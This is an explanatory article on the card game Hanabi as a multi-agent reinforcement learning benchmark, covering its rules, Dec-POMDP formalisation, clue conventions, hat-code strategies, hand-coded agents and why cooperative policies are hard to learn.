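# Hanabi as a test of cooperation for multi-agent reinforcement learning

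## What is Hanabi, and what problem does it set a learning agent?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who share a single score. Players can see everyone's cards but their own. They depend on their teammates to tell them what they hold, but teammates may talk about the cards only in a fixed form and a limited number of times. The French designer Antoine Bauza created the game, which came out in 2010 and won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known prize for board games, in 2013. Its name is the Japanese word for fireworks.

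Since 2019 Hanabi has also been a standard test in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) ranks it the most popular benchmark among fully cooperative games with hidden information. Hanabi players must share information to do well, but the rules make that difficult.

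### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, yellow, green, white and blue). Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Five complete stacks use 25 cards, and the other 25 are duplicates. Players hold their cards facing outward, with five cards each in a two- or three-player game and four each in a four- or five-player game. The team shares eight information tokens and three lives.

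Players take turns, and nobody may pass. On a turn a player can give a clue, discard a card or play one.

To give a clue, a player uses one information token, names one colour or rank, and points to every matching card in a teammate's hand. If the teammate has two green cards, a player who names green has to point to both. When the tokens run out, nobody can give a clue until the team regains a token. The French rulebook from the publisher, Cocktail Games (2019), also permits a clue that matches nothing, such as "you have no white cards". *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, excludes such clues.

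Discarding puts a card face up on the discard pile, where everyone can consult it, and regains one token for the team. A player may not discard while the team has all eight tokens. Playing a card succeeds if the card is the next one its colour needs. A successful 5 completes its colour and earns the team a token if it has fewer than eight. If the card does not fit, it is a misplay. The card goes to the discard pile without earning a token, and the team loses a life. Players may play a card they know nothing about. After a play or a discard, the player draws a replacement without looking at it.

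The game ends at once if the team loses its third life or completes all five stacks. Otherwise, after someone draws the last card of the deck, every player, including the one who drew it, takes one more turn, and then the game ends. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. On the rulebook's scale, 16 to 20 is excellent, 21 to 24 extraordinary and 25 legendary. Some shuffles make 25 impossible. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Wemmenhove and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a deck with all the 1s at the bottom.

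Researchers have scored lost games differently, which affects how to read any table of Hanabi results. Under the strict score, a team that loses its third life gets zero. This is the published rule, according to the English rules reproduced in *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (Baffier, Chiu and colleagues, 2016). Under the lenient score, which *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls "partial" scoring, the team keeps the points it has made. A team that loses its third life with 18 cards on the stacks scores 0 under the strict score and 18 under the lenient one. Bard and colleagues use the strict score and point out that much of the earlier research used the lenient one.

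### Three turns, seen from each seat

Bard and colleagues illustrate the game with a four-player position. The green and white stacks stand at 1 and the yellow stack at 2, while red and blue have not started. The team has six tokens and all three lives, and both green 2s lie in the discard pile, so the green stack can never grow. It is Player 0's turn. Player 0 sees these hands:

| Player | Cards, left to right |
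|---|---|
| 1 | white 4, yellow 1, green 3, red 1 |
| 2 | red 5, blue 1, red 2, yellow 3 |
| 3 | blue 5, blue 3, blue 4, blue 2 |

Suppose Player 0 tells Player 2 that their second card is a 1. This hint leaves the team with five information tokens. Players 1 and 3 can see that the card is the blue 1 and that it can be played successfully. Player 2 is the only one who can play it but cannot see this.

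Player 2 can count the 1s, of which the deck has fifteen. Three are at the bottom of the green, white and yellow stacks, and Player 1 holds a yellow 1 and a red 1. If Player 0 has none and the discard pile contains only the green 2s, ten remain unseen: two green, two white, one yellow, two red and three blue. Only a red or blue 1 can be played safely, and those make up five of the ten. Going only by the literal content of the clue, Player 2 has an even chance of losing a life by playing the card.

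Player 1 moves next and holds a playable red 1, which everyone else can see, but has been told nothing about it. So Player 1 uses another token, leaving four, to tell Player 2 that their second card is blue. Player 2 now knows the card must be the blue 1, plays it safely on the third turn, and draws a new card, which the other three can see.

On Player 3's turn, they hold all the cards needed to finish the blue stack but don't know it. Every other player can see which card Player 3 should play.

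The team has used two tokens, a quarter of its original stock, to score one point, a rate it cannot sustain for long. Player 2 might also have done better than the count suggests by asking why Player 0 mentioned that card at all. Good teams rely heavily on such inferences, which are sound only if Player 0 chooses clues for the reason Player 2 supposes.

A probability distribution over the hidden cards, like the one Player 2 worked out, is a belief. It rests on the cards a player has seen and on some assumption about how the others act. Clues that miss a card contribute too, because pointing at every 1 in a hand also shows that the remaining cards are not 1s. Fukushima and colleagues work through a two-player case in which clues have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, and the player can see one further copy each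 of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Eight unseen cards match the description:

- one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5;
- one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5.

The red 2 and the two blue 4s would fit, so the chance of a misplay is 5 in 8 if the partner's clues mean only what they literally state. Fukushima and colleagues use this figure as a baseline for measuring how much less often people actually fail.

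### The problem as a learning agent meets it

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the results of its own actions, without being shown correct moves. After it acts, it receives a number called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, based on what it has seen so far. In Hanabi the natural reward is the score.

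The usual way to train such an agent is self-play, in which the agent plays with copies of itself and a single learning process controls every player. The term also applies to testing, so a "self-play score" is the score of a team of copies of one agent. Researchers have long used self-play in competitive games such as chess and Go. In a cooperative game, it means the agent learns only with teammates who share its habits exactly.

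Formally, the problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which describes a team whose members share one reward but see different parts of the situation and act separately. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) defines a Dec-POMDP as nine items, each of which has a counterpart in the card game.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Hanabi |
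|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | the order of the deck, all hands, stacks, discards, tokens, lives, and whose turn it is |
| n | the number of agents | two to five |
| Aⁱ | the actions of agent i | with two players, 20: discard one of five cards, play one of five, or clue one of five colours or five ranks |
| Oⁱ | the observations agent i may receive | everything in the state except the agent's own cards and the order of the deck |
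| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | the rules of play |
| R | the reward, one number for the whole team | the change in the score |
| Uⁱ | the probability of each observation for agent i | the rule that every player sees a card except its holder |
| H | the horizon, or greatest number of steps | 89 turns |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1 | how much a later point counts beside an earlier one |

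In a Dec-POMDP, all agents act at every step, but Hanabi's players take turns, so at each step all but one of them have only a move that does nothing. All the randomness comes from the shuffle. If the state includes the order of the deck, every action has exactly one result. Alternatively, the state can leave out the deck, with each draw treated as a chance event.

The figure of 89 comes from a proof by Grooten and colleagues. To make a game last as long as possible, two players would spend all eight tokens on clues, then alternate discards and clues until the deck's 40 cards ran out. The eight opening clues, 40 discards, 39 clues between the discards and two final turns add up to 89. They also prove that a perfect game, one that ends with all 25 points, can last at most 71 turns. The human games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected from hanab.live averaged about 66 turns with two players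 and 58 with three.

An agent's policy in this model depends on its whole action-observation history and not just on what it sees now. For agent i at time t the history is

τₜⁱ = (a₀ⁱ, o₁ⁱ, a₁ⁱ, …, aₜ₋₁ⁱ, oₜⁱ),

where each a is something the agent did and each o something it then observed. The policy πⁱ(aₜⁱ | τₜⁱ) is the probability of an action given that history. In the position above, Player 2 needed a clue from two turns earlier in order to play the blue 1 safely, and the history is where that clue sits. The team's joint policy is the product of the separate ones:

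π(aₜ | τₜ) = π¹(aₜ¹ | τₜ¹) × … × πⁿ(aₜⁿ | τₜⁿ).

The product form expresses the central restriction of the game, since each factor contains only one player's history. The players may agree on their policies in any detail beforehand. Once the cards are dealt, however, Player 3 cannot see the blue 2 that the others see, so Player 3's choice can depend on that card only through the others' actions.

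The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

with the sum running to step H. The rewards are changes in the score, so they add up to the final score. With γ set to 1, J(π) is simply the average number of points the team would make over very many games.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of such problems to the combination of hidden information and separate decisions. To act optimally, an agent would in principle have to maintain a belief about the state and the other agents' policies or histories, which is usually infeasible to compute exactly. The number of possible situations adds to the difficulty. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, five-player Hanabi has more than 5 × 10²⁷ possible deals.

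### How it differs from chess, poker and talking games

In Hanabi, players cooperate, and each sees everyone's hand but their own. They would tell each other everything if the rules let them. Poker also hides cards, but its players are rivals who know their own hands and lose money by revealing them. In chess, both players see the whole board, so they have no hidden information to communicate.

Hanabi also differs from chess and two-player poker in a less visible way, which may matter more for learning agents. Those games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Bard and colleagues explain that an agent can therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. There may be several equilibria, but they are interchangeable, and an agent that plays its part in any of them is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent.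 An agent has no such guarantee in Hanabi. How well its policy works depends on its teammates' policies, and a player who follows one excellent system can do badly with a teammate who follows another.

Before Hanabi, researchers had studied communication between learning agents mostly in tasks with a separate channel for messages. Tessera and colleagues examine two such tasks from the Multi-Particle Environments, a set of simple simulated worlds. In Speaker-Listener, a speaker that cannot move knows which target a listener should reach and sends the listener messages through a narrow channel. In Simple Reference, both agents move, each sees the other's goal, and the channel between them is wider. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a message carries no penalty and changes only what the receiver knows.

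Hanabi has no separate communication channel. Giving a clue uses up a turn that the player could have spent playing or discarding, and it uses up a token, which someone will have to discard a card to recover. Agents can't give a clue just any meaning, because it has to be true and complete. Everyone also sees every play and discard, so those moves carry information too, whether or not the player meant them to. Bard and colleagues compare Hanabi most closely to the bidding round of bridge, where partners also have to inform each other through moves that count in the game.

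People playing Hanabi in person can get around the limits on communication by hesitating or glancing at a card, and the Cocktail Games rulebook lets groups decide which remarks to allow. In a software version, players can communicate only through their moves.

### The Hanabi Learning Environment

Researchers from DeepMind and Google Brain released that software, the Hanabi Learning Environment, in February 2019 with the first version of their paper. They said they chose the game because reasoning about other agents' beliefs and intentions, which psychologists call theory of mind, is central to play. As evidence, Bard and colleagues pointed to human beginners, who in their first game play cards they have only partly identified, trusting that a teammate had a reason for the clue. This is a good argument about how people learn Hanabi, but it does not establish that a machine must learn it the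 same way.

Google DeepMind's *hanabi_learning_environment* (2019) enforces the rules, gives each agent the information it may see and accepts a numbered action in return. A turn takes around a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, which suits methods that need enormous numbers of games. The environment also includes smaller versions of the game for debugging, including one with two colours, two cards per player, three tokens and a single life. The repository is now archived and its code last changed in February 2023, but other libraries include the game.

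PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent environments, includes *Hanabi*. According to its documentation, an agent in the two-player game receives a string of 658 zeros and ones. The partner's five cards take up 125 of them. Others encode the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens and lives, the number of cards left in the deck, and the details of the most recent action. The largest part, 350 of the 658, records what the clues have revealed. For each of the ten cards in the two hands, it shows which of the 25 identities are still possible given the clues so far, and whether a clue has directly named the card's colour or rank.

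Bard and colleagues supply this record by default, including the negative information from clues that did not match a card, because they thought people find remembering clues a tedious distraction from the real game. Researchers who want agents to remember clues themselves can choose a minimal observation without the record. The record covers only what clues literally state, so an agent still needs its own memory to know who gave a clue four turns ago and what else that player could have done.

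The reward in PettingZoo's version follows the strict score. Each successful play immediately earns one point, but if the team loses its third life, the final reward cancels all the points it has collected. If the team has 18 points when this happens, the final reward is −18.

The software came with two challenges. One, the self-play challenge, is to learn a joint policy with a high expected score purely through self-play. Bard and colleagues split it into two regimes. In the sample-limited regime, an agent may train for at most 100 million steps, where each turn by any player counts as a step. They based the limit on how quickly Rainbow, an existing learning algorithm, reached a decent score. The unlimited regime has no cap on experience or computing power, and their own experiments in it used up to 20 billion steps. In *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post announcing the release, Bellemare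 put this at roughly 300 million games, or 166 million hours of play for people who take 30 seconds over a move. By the same ratio, even the sample-limited regime allows about 1.5 million games, far more than any human team could play.

For both regimes, Bard and colleagues asked researchers to report the mean and spread of scores over at least 1,000 games, along with the share of perfect games. These figures describe the training run with the highest final average. This is a sensible measure of what a method can reach, but a method that succeeds in one run out of ten can look as good as one that succeeds every time. They also asked for the training curves of all the runs, which help readers tell these cases apart.

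The ad hoc challenge tests ad hoc teamwork, which means playing well with teammates of any origin, with or without a chance to observe them first. In this challenge, the agent receives records of ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves, then joins their team for a single game. Afterwards it loses its memory of them and the trial starts again, at least 1,000 times for each team. The teammates come from a pool of agents that the learner did not encounter in training and that should differ widely in how they play.

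With three or more players, copies of one pool agent fill all the remaining seats. If they were different agents, the team might fail because those agents could not coordinate with each other, and the result would unfairly count against the agent being tested.

Bard and colleagues thought self-play would probably be the easier of the two challenges. It was also much easier to set up, because it needs only the agent itself. The ad hoc test needs a pool of partners, and in 2019 they could describe a good pool but had no standard one to offer. Dizdarević and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most progress since then had been in self-play, and that researchers testing agents for play with people still had no common set of partners.

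## How can a team score almost 25 with so few clues?

A two-player team that scores all 25 points can give at most 29 clues, and larger teams can give fewer. Strong teams make a clue convey more than its literal content. People do this by asking why a teammate chose that clue. Computer players can also use a code in which each clue stands for a number, so that one clue gives instructions to every teammate.

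### The clue budget

Bard and colleagues reach the figure of 29 by counting cards. Two players hold ten cards between them, which leaves 40 in the deck. They replace every card they play or discard, so they have got rid of 40 by the time the deck runs out, and each can play one more on their last turn. A perfect game needs 25 successful plays, so at least 23 have to come before the deck runs out. That leaves room for at most 17 discards. Besides the tokens from those, the team has its original eight and one from each of the first four colours it completes. Completing the fifth ends the game, so its token comes too late. The total is

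8 + 17 + 4 = 29.

Larger teams hold more cards, so their decks run out sooner. The same count gives these limits for a perfect game:

| Players | Cards in the deck after the deal | Plays needed before it runs out | Most discards | Most clues | Most turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 23 | 17 | 29 | 71 |
| 3 | 35 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 63 |
| 4 | 34 | 21 | 13 | 25 | 63 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 57 |

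The last column adds the 25 plays to the discards and clues. The totals match the upper limits that Grooten and colleagues proved using a different method. A five-player team has fewer clues than cards to play.

Telling someone both the colour and the rank of a card takes two clues, so a team that identified its 25 cards one at a time would need 50. The actual shortage is a little smaller because one clue can cover several cards and a player does not always need both facts. For example, every 1 is playable before any stack has started, so teams often open by pointing out 1s.

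But the clue that covers the most cards is often not the one the team needs. In the four-player position from the previous section, Player 3 holds four blue cards. Naming blue would tell them something about all four, but none can be played until someone plays the blue 1. Teams also have to use clues to protect cards, especially the 5s, since each colour has only one. And the limit of 29 depends on the players discarding 17 cards without losing any they need, which is difficult when they don't know what they are holding.

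Van den Bergh's thesis *Hanabi* (2015) simulated three-player teams that took clues literally. The players played cards they knew would fit. Otherwise they discarded a card they knew to be useless, gave a clue if they had a token, or discarded by a fixed rule. The best of 16 combinations of rules for choosing clues and discards averaged 13.1 points. Scores improved when players also played cards with at least a 60% chance of fitting, but perfect games remained very rare. The players were crude in other ways too, so literal reading does not explain the whole shortfall, but Van den Bergh noted that the simulations left out the implicit information in clues.

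### Reading a teammate's intent

In the same four-player position, Player 1 holds a white 4, a yellow 1, a green 3 and a red 1. Player 2 holds a red 5, a blue 1, a red 2 and a yellow 3. The red and blue stacks are empty.

Suppose Player 0 tells Player 1 that their fourth card is red. Taken literally, this is weak evidence that the card is playable. Player 1 can see a red 5 and a red 2 in Player 2's hand. If Player 0 holds no red cards, eight remain unseen: three 1s, one 2, two 3s and two 4s. Only a 1 is playable, so the chance is 3 in 8.

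Player 1 can do much better by considering what other clues Player 0 could have given. Player 0 could have pointed out Player 2's playable blue 1. Choosing not to makes little sense unless Player 1's red card is also playable, so Player 1 can assume the card is the red 1 and play it.

Bard and colleagues draw a further inference from the same clue. If Player 0 wanted Player 1 to play a 1, the obvious clue was "1". Player 0 probably named red instead because Player 1 has another 1 that can't be played, and the rank clue would have pointed to both cards. Player 1 does have another, the yellow 1, and has now learned something about it even though the red clue did not point to it.

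Inferences like these depend on conventions, which are shared understandings of what an action means beyond its literal content. Conventions also make silence informative. If a team always points out a certain kind of card, a player who hears nothing can infer they probably don't have one.

The finesse, a favourite tactic of experienced players, takes this reasoning further and gets two cards played for one token. In the same position it goes like this:

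1. Player 0 tells Player 2 that their third card is a 2.
2. Player 2 assumes that the card is playable and asks which 2 it could be. The yellow stack already has its 2, both green 2s are gone, and the red and blue stacks still need their 1s. Only the white 2 would fit, so Player 2 plans to play the card as the white 2. In fact it is the red 2.
3. Player 1 moves first and can see both the red 2 and the mistake that Player 2 is about to make. Player 0 can see them too, so the clue looks like a blunder. It makes sense only if the red stack will have its 1 before Player 2's turn. Nobody but Player 1 moves in between, so Player 1 must be holding the red 1.
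4. Player 1 has had no clue about any card and still has to pick the right one. Bard and colleagues suggest a predictable position, such as the card drawn most recently. If players add new cards on the right, that is the red 1. Player 1 plays it.
5. Player 2 plays the red 2, which now fits.

Here the team spends one token and scores two points, whereas in the previous section's line of play it spent two tokens to get the blue 1 onto its stack. Player 2 can play the 2 without understanding what happened, because the card now fits whether it is white or red. A more attentive Player 2 would wonder why Player 1 had just played a card that nobody had mentioned, and would work out that the 2 is red.

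The risk is in step 3. If Player 1 thinks the clue is an ordinary mistake and does something else, Player 2 misplays, and the team loses a life and one of its two red 2s. Player 1 may also lose a life by playing from the wrong position. Experienced groups therefore agree on such details in advance. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, part of a published system of conventions, tells players in Player 1's situation to look for a match among the cards they have had clues about, and only then to play their other cards from left to right.

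A clue about a 2 can also mean that the card should be saved. *Hanabi II* (2023), a class handout, lists this as a universal convention for a 2 that its holder would otherwise discard next. Player 2 has to know which meaning applies before starting the reasoning above.

### Instructing four players with one clue

The code comes from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud in turn, and may agree on a plan beforehand. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, de Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a plan under which the last four are always right. The first person says "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" if they see an even number. Suppose they say "blue", and the second person sees one blue hat among the remaining three people. That hat alone makes the count odd, so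 the second person's hat must be red. The others work out theirs in the same way. The first person has a 50% chance of being right, so the group averages 4.5 correct guesses.

The plan also works with eight colours. The players number the colours from 0 to 7, and the first person announces the sum of the numbers they see, modulo 8 (the remainder after dividing by 8). Everyone else subtracts the numbers they see, except the first person's, from the announced number. The result, modulo 8, is the number of their own hat.

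Cox and colleagues' recommendation strategy for five-player Hanabi treats each hand as a hat. Its "colour" is the move that the holder ought to make. The clue-giver cannot announce a number directly, but can choose whom to give a clue to and whether to name a rank or a colour. With four teammates, that makes eight kinds of clue, one for each number:

| Number | As a recommendation | As a clue |
|---|---|---|
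| 0 | play your first card | a rank, to the first player on the left |
| 1 | play your second card | a rank, to the second player |
| 2 | play your third card | a rank, to the third player |
| 3 | play your fourth card | a rank, to the fourth player |
| 4 | discard your first card | a colour, to the first player |
| 5 | discard your second card | a colour, to the second player |
| 6 | discard your third card | a colour, to the third player |
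| 7 | discard your fourth card | a colour, to the fourth player |

All the players must assign the same number to a given hand, so the strategy fixes the order of preference. It recommends playing a playable 5 first, then the playable card of lowest rank. If the hand has no playable card, it recommends discarding a duplicate of a card already on the stacks, then the highest card that is not the last of its kind, and otherwise the first card. Bouzy (2017), in the slides *Hanabi: Playing and Learning*, describes such a rule as a public program, which takes a hand and returns a recommendation.

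Say that player A is about to give a clue, and that players B, C, D and E sit in that order to A's left. A looks at their hands and finds the recommendations 3, 0, 6 and 5. They add up to 14, which is 6 modulo 8. The clue for 6 is a colour clue to the third player, so A names any colour in D's hand. Everyone hears it and knows that it stands for 6. Each receiver then subtracts the three recommendations they can see:

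| Player | Recommendations they see | Their sum | 6 minus the sum, modulo 8 | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0, 6, 5 | 11 | 3 | play your fourth card |
| C | 3, 6, 5 | 14 | 0 | play your first card |
| D | 3, 0, 5 | 8 | 6 | discard your third card |
| E | 3, 0, 6 | 9 | 5 | discard your second card |

A number from 0 to 7 would normally be enough to identify a move for only one player. Here it works for four, because each receiver already knows three of the numbers in the sum and can work out their own. They know those three because players see every hand except their own, the same rule that makes Hanabi hard.

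B now plays a card, which changes the stacks, so C's instruction may be out of date. If A had told both B and C to play a red 2, for instance, C's card would be a misplay. C takes this risk as long as the team has lost fewer than two lives. If more than one card has been played since the clue, players ignore any instruction to play. D has been told to discard, but under the strategy a player gives a clue instead whenever the team has a token. D will therefore usually send a new number, which replaces E's instruction before E can act on it. In Cox and colleagues' simulations, teams using the strategy often lost two lives but never a third.

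They also devised an information strategy, which uses the same eight kinds of clue to tell players what they hold. For every card, the players keep a table of the identities it could still have, based only on what everybody knows. Each clue concerns the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable. The players divide that card's possible identities into eight groups by a fixed rule, and the number a player recovers identifies the group their card belongs to.

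In one example, a card could have any of 16 identities, divided into eight groups. The three 1s that the team no longer needs form one group, six other identities get a group each, and the remaining seven share the last group. A single clue may therefore identify the card exactly, and a second always will unless the card is useless.

Cox and colleagues simulated a million five-player games with each strategy. For comparison, they simulated players who cheated by looking at their own cards but otherwise chose their moves as in the information strategy.

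| Strategy | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 23.00 | 16% |
| Information | 24.68 | 76% |
| Cheating | 24.87 | 91% |

With the information strategy, being unable to see their own cards cost the players only about a fifth of a point per game.

### Four agents written by hand

Before learning agents became strong, programmers had built good Hanabi players by coding their strategies by hand. Bard and colleagues tested four of these programs as benchmarks for their own learning agents. Two rely on inferences like those human players make, and two use the hat code.

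SmartBot keeps track of what everyone publicly knows about each hand. It can therefore recognise when it knows more about one of its own cards than its teammates realise. If it plays or discards that card, they don't have to waste a clue on it. This works only if the teammates follow SmartBot's policy too.

FireFlower follows a set of human-style conventions. For each possible move, it estimates how its partner is likely to respond, and it picks the move with the best expected result. Its creator designed it to get a perfect score as often as possible, even if that lowers its average score somewhat.

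HatBot uses Cox and colleagues' recommendation strategy. Jeff Wu's WTFWThat uses a variant of their information strategy that works with two to five players.

The table gives average strict scores for teams of copies of each agent, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
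| FireFlower | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 (0.28%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |

A ranking by average score can differ from a ranking by number of perfect games. With two players, SmartBot has the higher average, but FireFlower plays far more perfect games. SmartBot has a setting that lets it risk lives on uncertain plays. With three or more players, this setting increases the number of perfect games but lowers the average, so Bard and colleagues switched it on only for two-player games.

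Cox and colleagues wondered whether any legal strategy could beat the average of 24.87 scored by their cheats, who saw their own cards. WTFWThat did, scoring 24.89 with five players. The cheats followed simple rules for what to do with their cards, so their average was not an upper limit. Bouzy reached 24.92 with five players by combining the hat code with search, but allowed clues that match no card, which Bard and colleagues' rules exclude.

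WTFWThat is the weakest of the three agents tested with two players and by far the strongest with four or five. O'Dwyer (2018) explains most of this pattern in *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* by describing how the code works. Wu noticed that a clue-giver can always send a given teammate at least three signals: a colour clue that touches the leftmost card, a rank clue that touches it, or a clue that misses it. Sometimes there are four, because a colour clue and a rank clue can both miss the card. A player with three teammates can therefore choose among 9 to 12 signals, and a player with four teammates can choose among 12 to 16.

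Each extra teammate increases the number of possible signals and is one more player who learns from each signal. In a two-player game, the code has three or four signals and a single receiver, so it is hardly better than an ordinary clue.

SmartBot does worse with more players, and with five it gets a perfect score in only about four of every 100,000 games. The clue budget falls from 29 with two players to 22 with five, and a human-style clue mostly helps the player who receives it. A finesse helps two players, but only when the cards allow it.

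### Why people rarely play this way

Cox and colleagues thought people could learn the recommendation strategy with a little practice and encouraged readers to try it. Bard and colleagues agree that it is learnable, though not very intuitive. O'Dwyer doubts that the code has any practical use for people, who "aren't that good at mental bit-twiddling". For every clue, each receiver must work out the right recommendation for three other hands, add them up and subtract the total from the clue's value. The information strategy is harder, because players must also keep a table of possibilities for every card.

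A small mistake can do a lot of damage. Suppose that in the example above B misjudges D's hand and takes its number to be 5 instead of 6. B then subtracts 10 from 6 and gets 4 modulo 8, which means "discard your first card", when the correct instruction was to play the fourth. B could not tell from the result that it was wrong.

The code is also useless with anyone who has not learned it. A newcomer in D's seat, told which of their cards are blue, would naturally assume that the clue was about those cards, but A picked the colour only because D was in the third seat. Human-style conventions can also fail with strangers, but a stranger has some chance of working out why a clue was given.

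### Deals that nobody can win

Van den Bergh describes two ways a deal can be impossible, even for a team that knows the order of the deck. In one, the players run out of room in their hands. Suppose that in a two-player game, one player is dealt all five 5s, the other is dealt five 4s, and the remaining 4s are next in the deck. The second player can discard the spare 4s, but soon the players hold the last 4 and the only 5 of every colour, and neither has drawn a 1. Once their clues run out, one of them has to give up a card the team needs.

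In the other, the team runs out of turns, for example when all the 1s are at the bottom of the deck. When a player draws the first 1, only 14 cards remain. The team can then make at most 14 successful plays before the deck is empty and one more per player afterward, so even five players cannot score more than 19.

Telling whether a deal can be won is difficult in general. *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* studies a version with a single player who knows the whole deck and needs no clues. The number of colours, ranks, copies and cards in hand can vary. Deciding whether this player can win is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Onorpienko (2025), in *NP-Completeness of Hanabi Game with Minimal Parameters*, found the smallest settings for which this remains true, below which the problem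 becomes easy to solve. These results describe how the difficulty grows with deck size, and they do not show that a typical 50-card deal is hard to judge.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out that no policy can guarantee an average of 25, because some deals are impossible to win. It is less clear how far below 25 the true limit lies. Van den Bergh counted the winnable deals exactly only for much simpler versions of the game and suggested simulation for larger ones.

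Every perfect game proves that its deal was winnable, so the win rates of strong agents give a rough upper bound on the share of impossible deals. Grooten and colleagues list a version of WTFWThat, improved by search during play, that won 96.4% of its four-player games and 95.5% of its five-player games. Allowing for sampling error, at most about 4% of four-player deals and 5% of five-player deals can be impossible. The best two-player agent on their list won 75.9% of its games, so the bound for two players is much looser, at about 24%.

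## Why is a good team policy hard to learn?

The best programs in the previous section score well because a person worked out a convention and wrote it into every player. Learning agents start without a convention and have only the score to learn from. A five-player team that followed the hat code would score very well, but a player gains nothing by being the first to adopt it.

### The meaning of a clue depends on the whole policy

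*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) points out that a clue's literal content would be just as informative if the player had picked the clue at random. To infer the intent behind it, a teammate has to know what the player would have done if the cards had been different.

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this inference as an application of Bayes' rule. Let h be one possible history of the game, including the hidden cards, and let B(h) be the player's belief that h is the true one. After a teammate takes action u, the new belief is

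P(h | u) = π(u | h) B(h) / Σ π(u | h′) B(h′),

where π(u | h) is the probability that the teammate would take action u after seeing what h would have shown them. The sum runs over every history h′ that the player cannot rule out. The meaning of an action therefore depends on the teammate's policy in situations that never occurred.

Take the earlier clue that told Player 1 their fourth card was red. Of the eight unseen red cards, three are playable 1s and one is a 2. The chance that Player 1 can play the card depends on when Player 0 would have given that clue:

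| Player 0 would name red if the card were | Cards that fit | Chance that it is playable |
|---|---|---|
| any red card | 8 | 3 in 8 |
| a 1 or a 2 | 4 | 3 in 4 |
| a 1 | 3 | certain |

Suppose the team follows the policy in the last row, and Player 0 then starts naming red for 2s as well, to stop Player 1 from discarding one. This changes one action in one situation, but it also makes the clue a less reliable sign of a 1. If Player 1 keeps playing every card marked this way, the team loses a life whenever the card is a 2. If Player 1 becomes more careful, some 1s stay in hand. Whether the change helps the team depends on how Player 1 responds and how often each case comes up.

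Bard and colleagues found that separately trained agents used the same kind of clue to mean different things. One agent used colour clues to mark the teammate's fourth card as probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to show which card the teammate could play.

Dynamic programming, a standard way of solving decision problems, works backwards from the end, finding the best decision in each later situation and using the results to evaluate earlier ones. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) explain in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that this method does not apply directly to the members of a team, because the value of what one player knows depends on the others' policies.

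An agent in a team also needs beliefs about what its teammates have seen. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the teammates' beliefs about the agent matter too, so beliefs about beliefs have no natural stopping point.

### Poor equilibria are stable

A small invented game shows how a team can get stuck. A listener has one card, which is playable with probability 1/2. A signaller sees the card and gives one of two clues, A or B, which have no built-in meaning. The listener then plays the card or holds it. Playing a playable card scores 1 point, playing an unplayable one loses 2, and holding scores 0.

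At first the signaller picks clues at random and the listener ignores them. A listener who played every card would average ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5, so it is better to hold. The table shows what happens when one or both of them change:

| Signaller | Listener | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| picks at random | always holds | 0 |
| gives A if the card is playable, B if not | always holds | 0 |
| picks at random | plays on A, holds on B | −0.25 |
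| gives A if the card is playable, B if not | plays on A, holds on B | 0.5 |

If both change together, the team gains half a point per card. If only the signaller changes, the team gains nothing, and if only the listener changes, it loses a quarter of a point. The starting position is therefore an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán points out that any game keeps its original equilibria when a free message channel is added, with messages that mean nothing and listeners who ignore them.

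A small improvement by the signaller does not help either. Because a misplay loses twice as much as a success gains, the listener should play a card given clue A only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be playable. Suppose the signaller moves towards a useful code and gives A for 60% of playable cards and 40% of unplayable ones. A card given clue A is then 60% likely to be playable, so the listener still does best to hold. The team's score has not changed, so a learning algorithm gets no feedback favouring further change in that direction.

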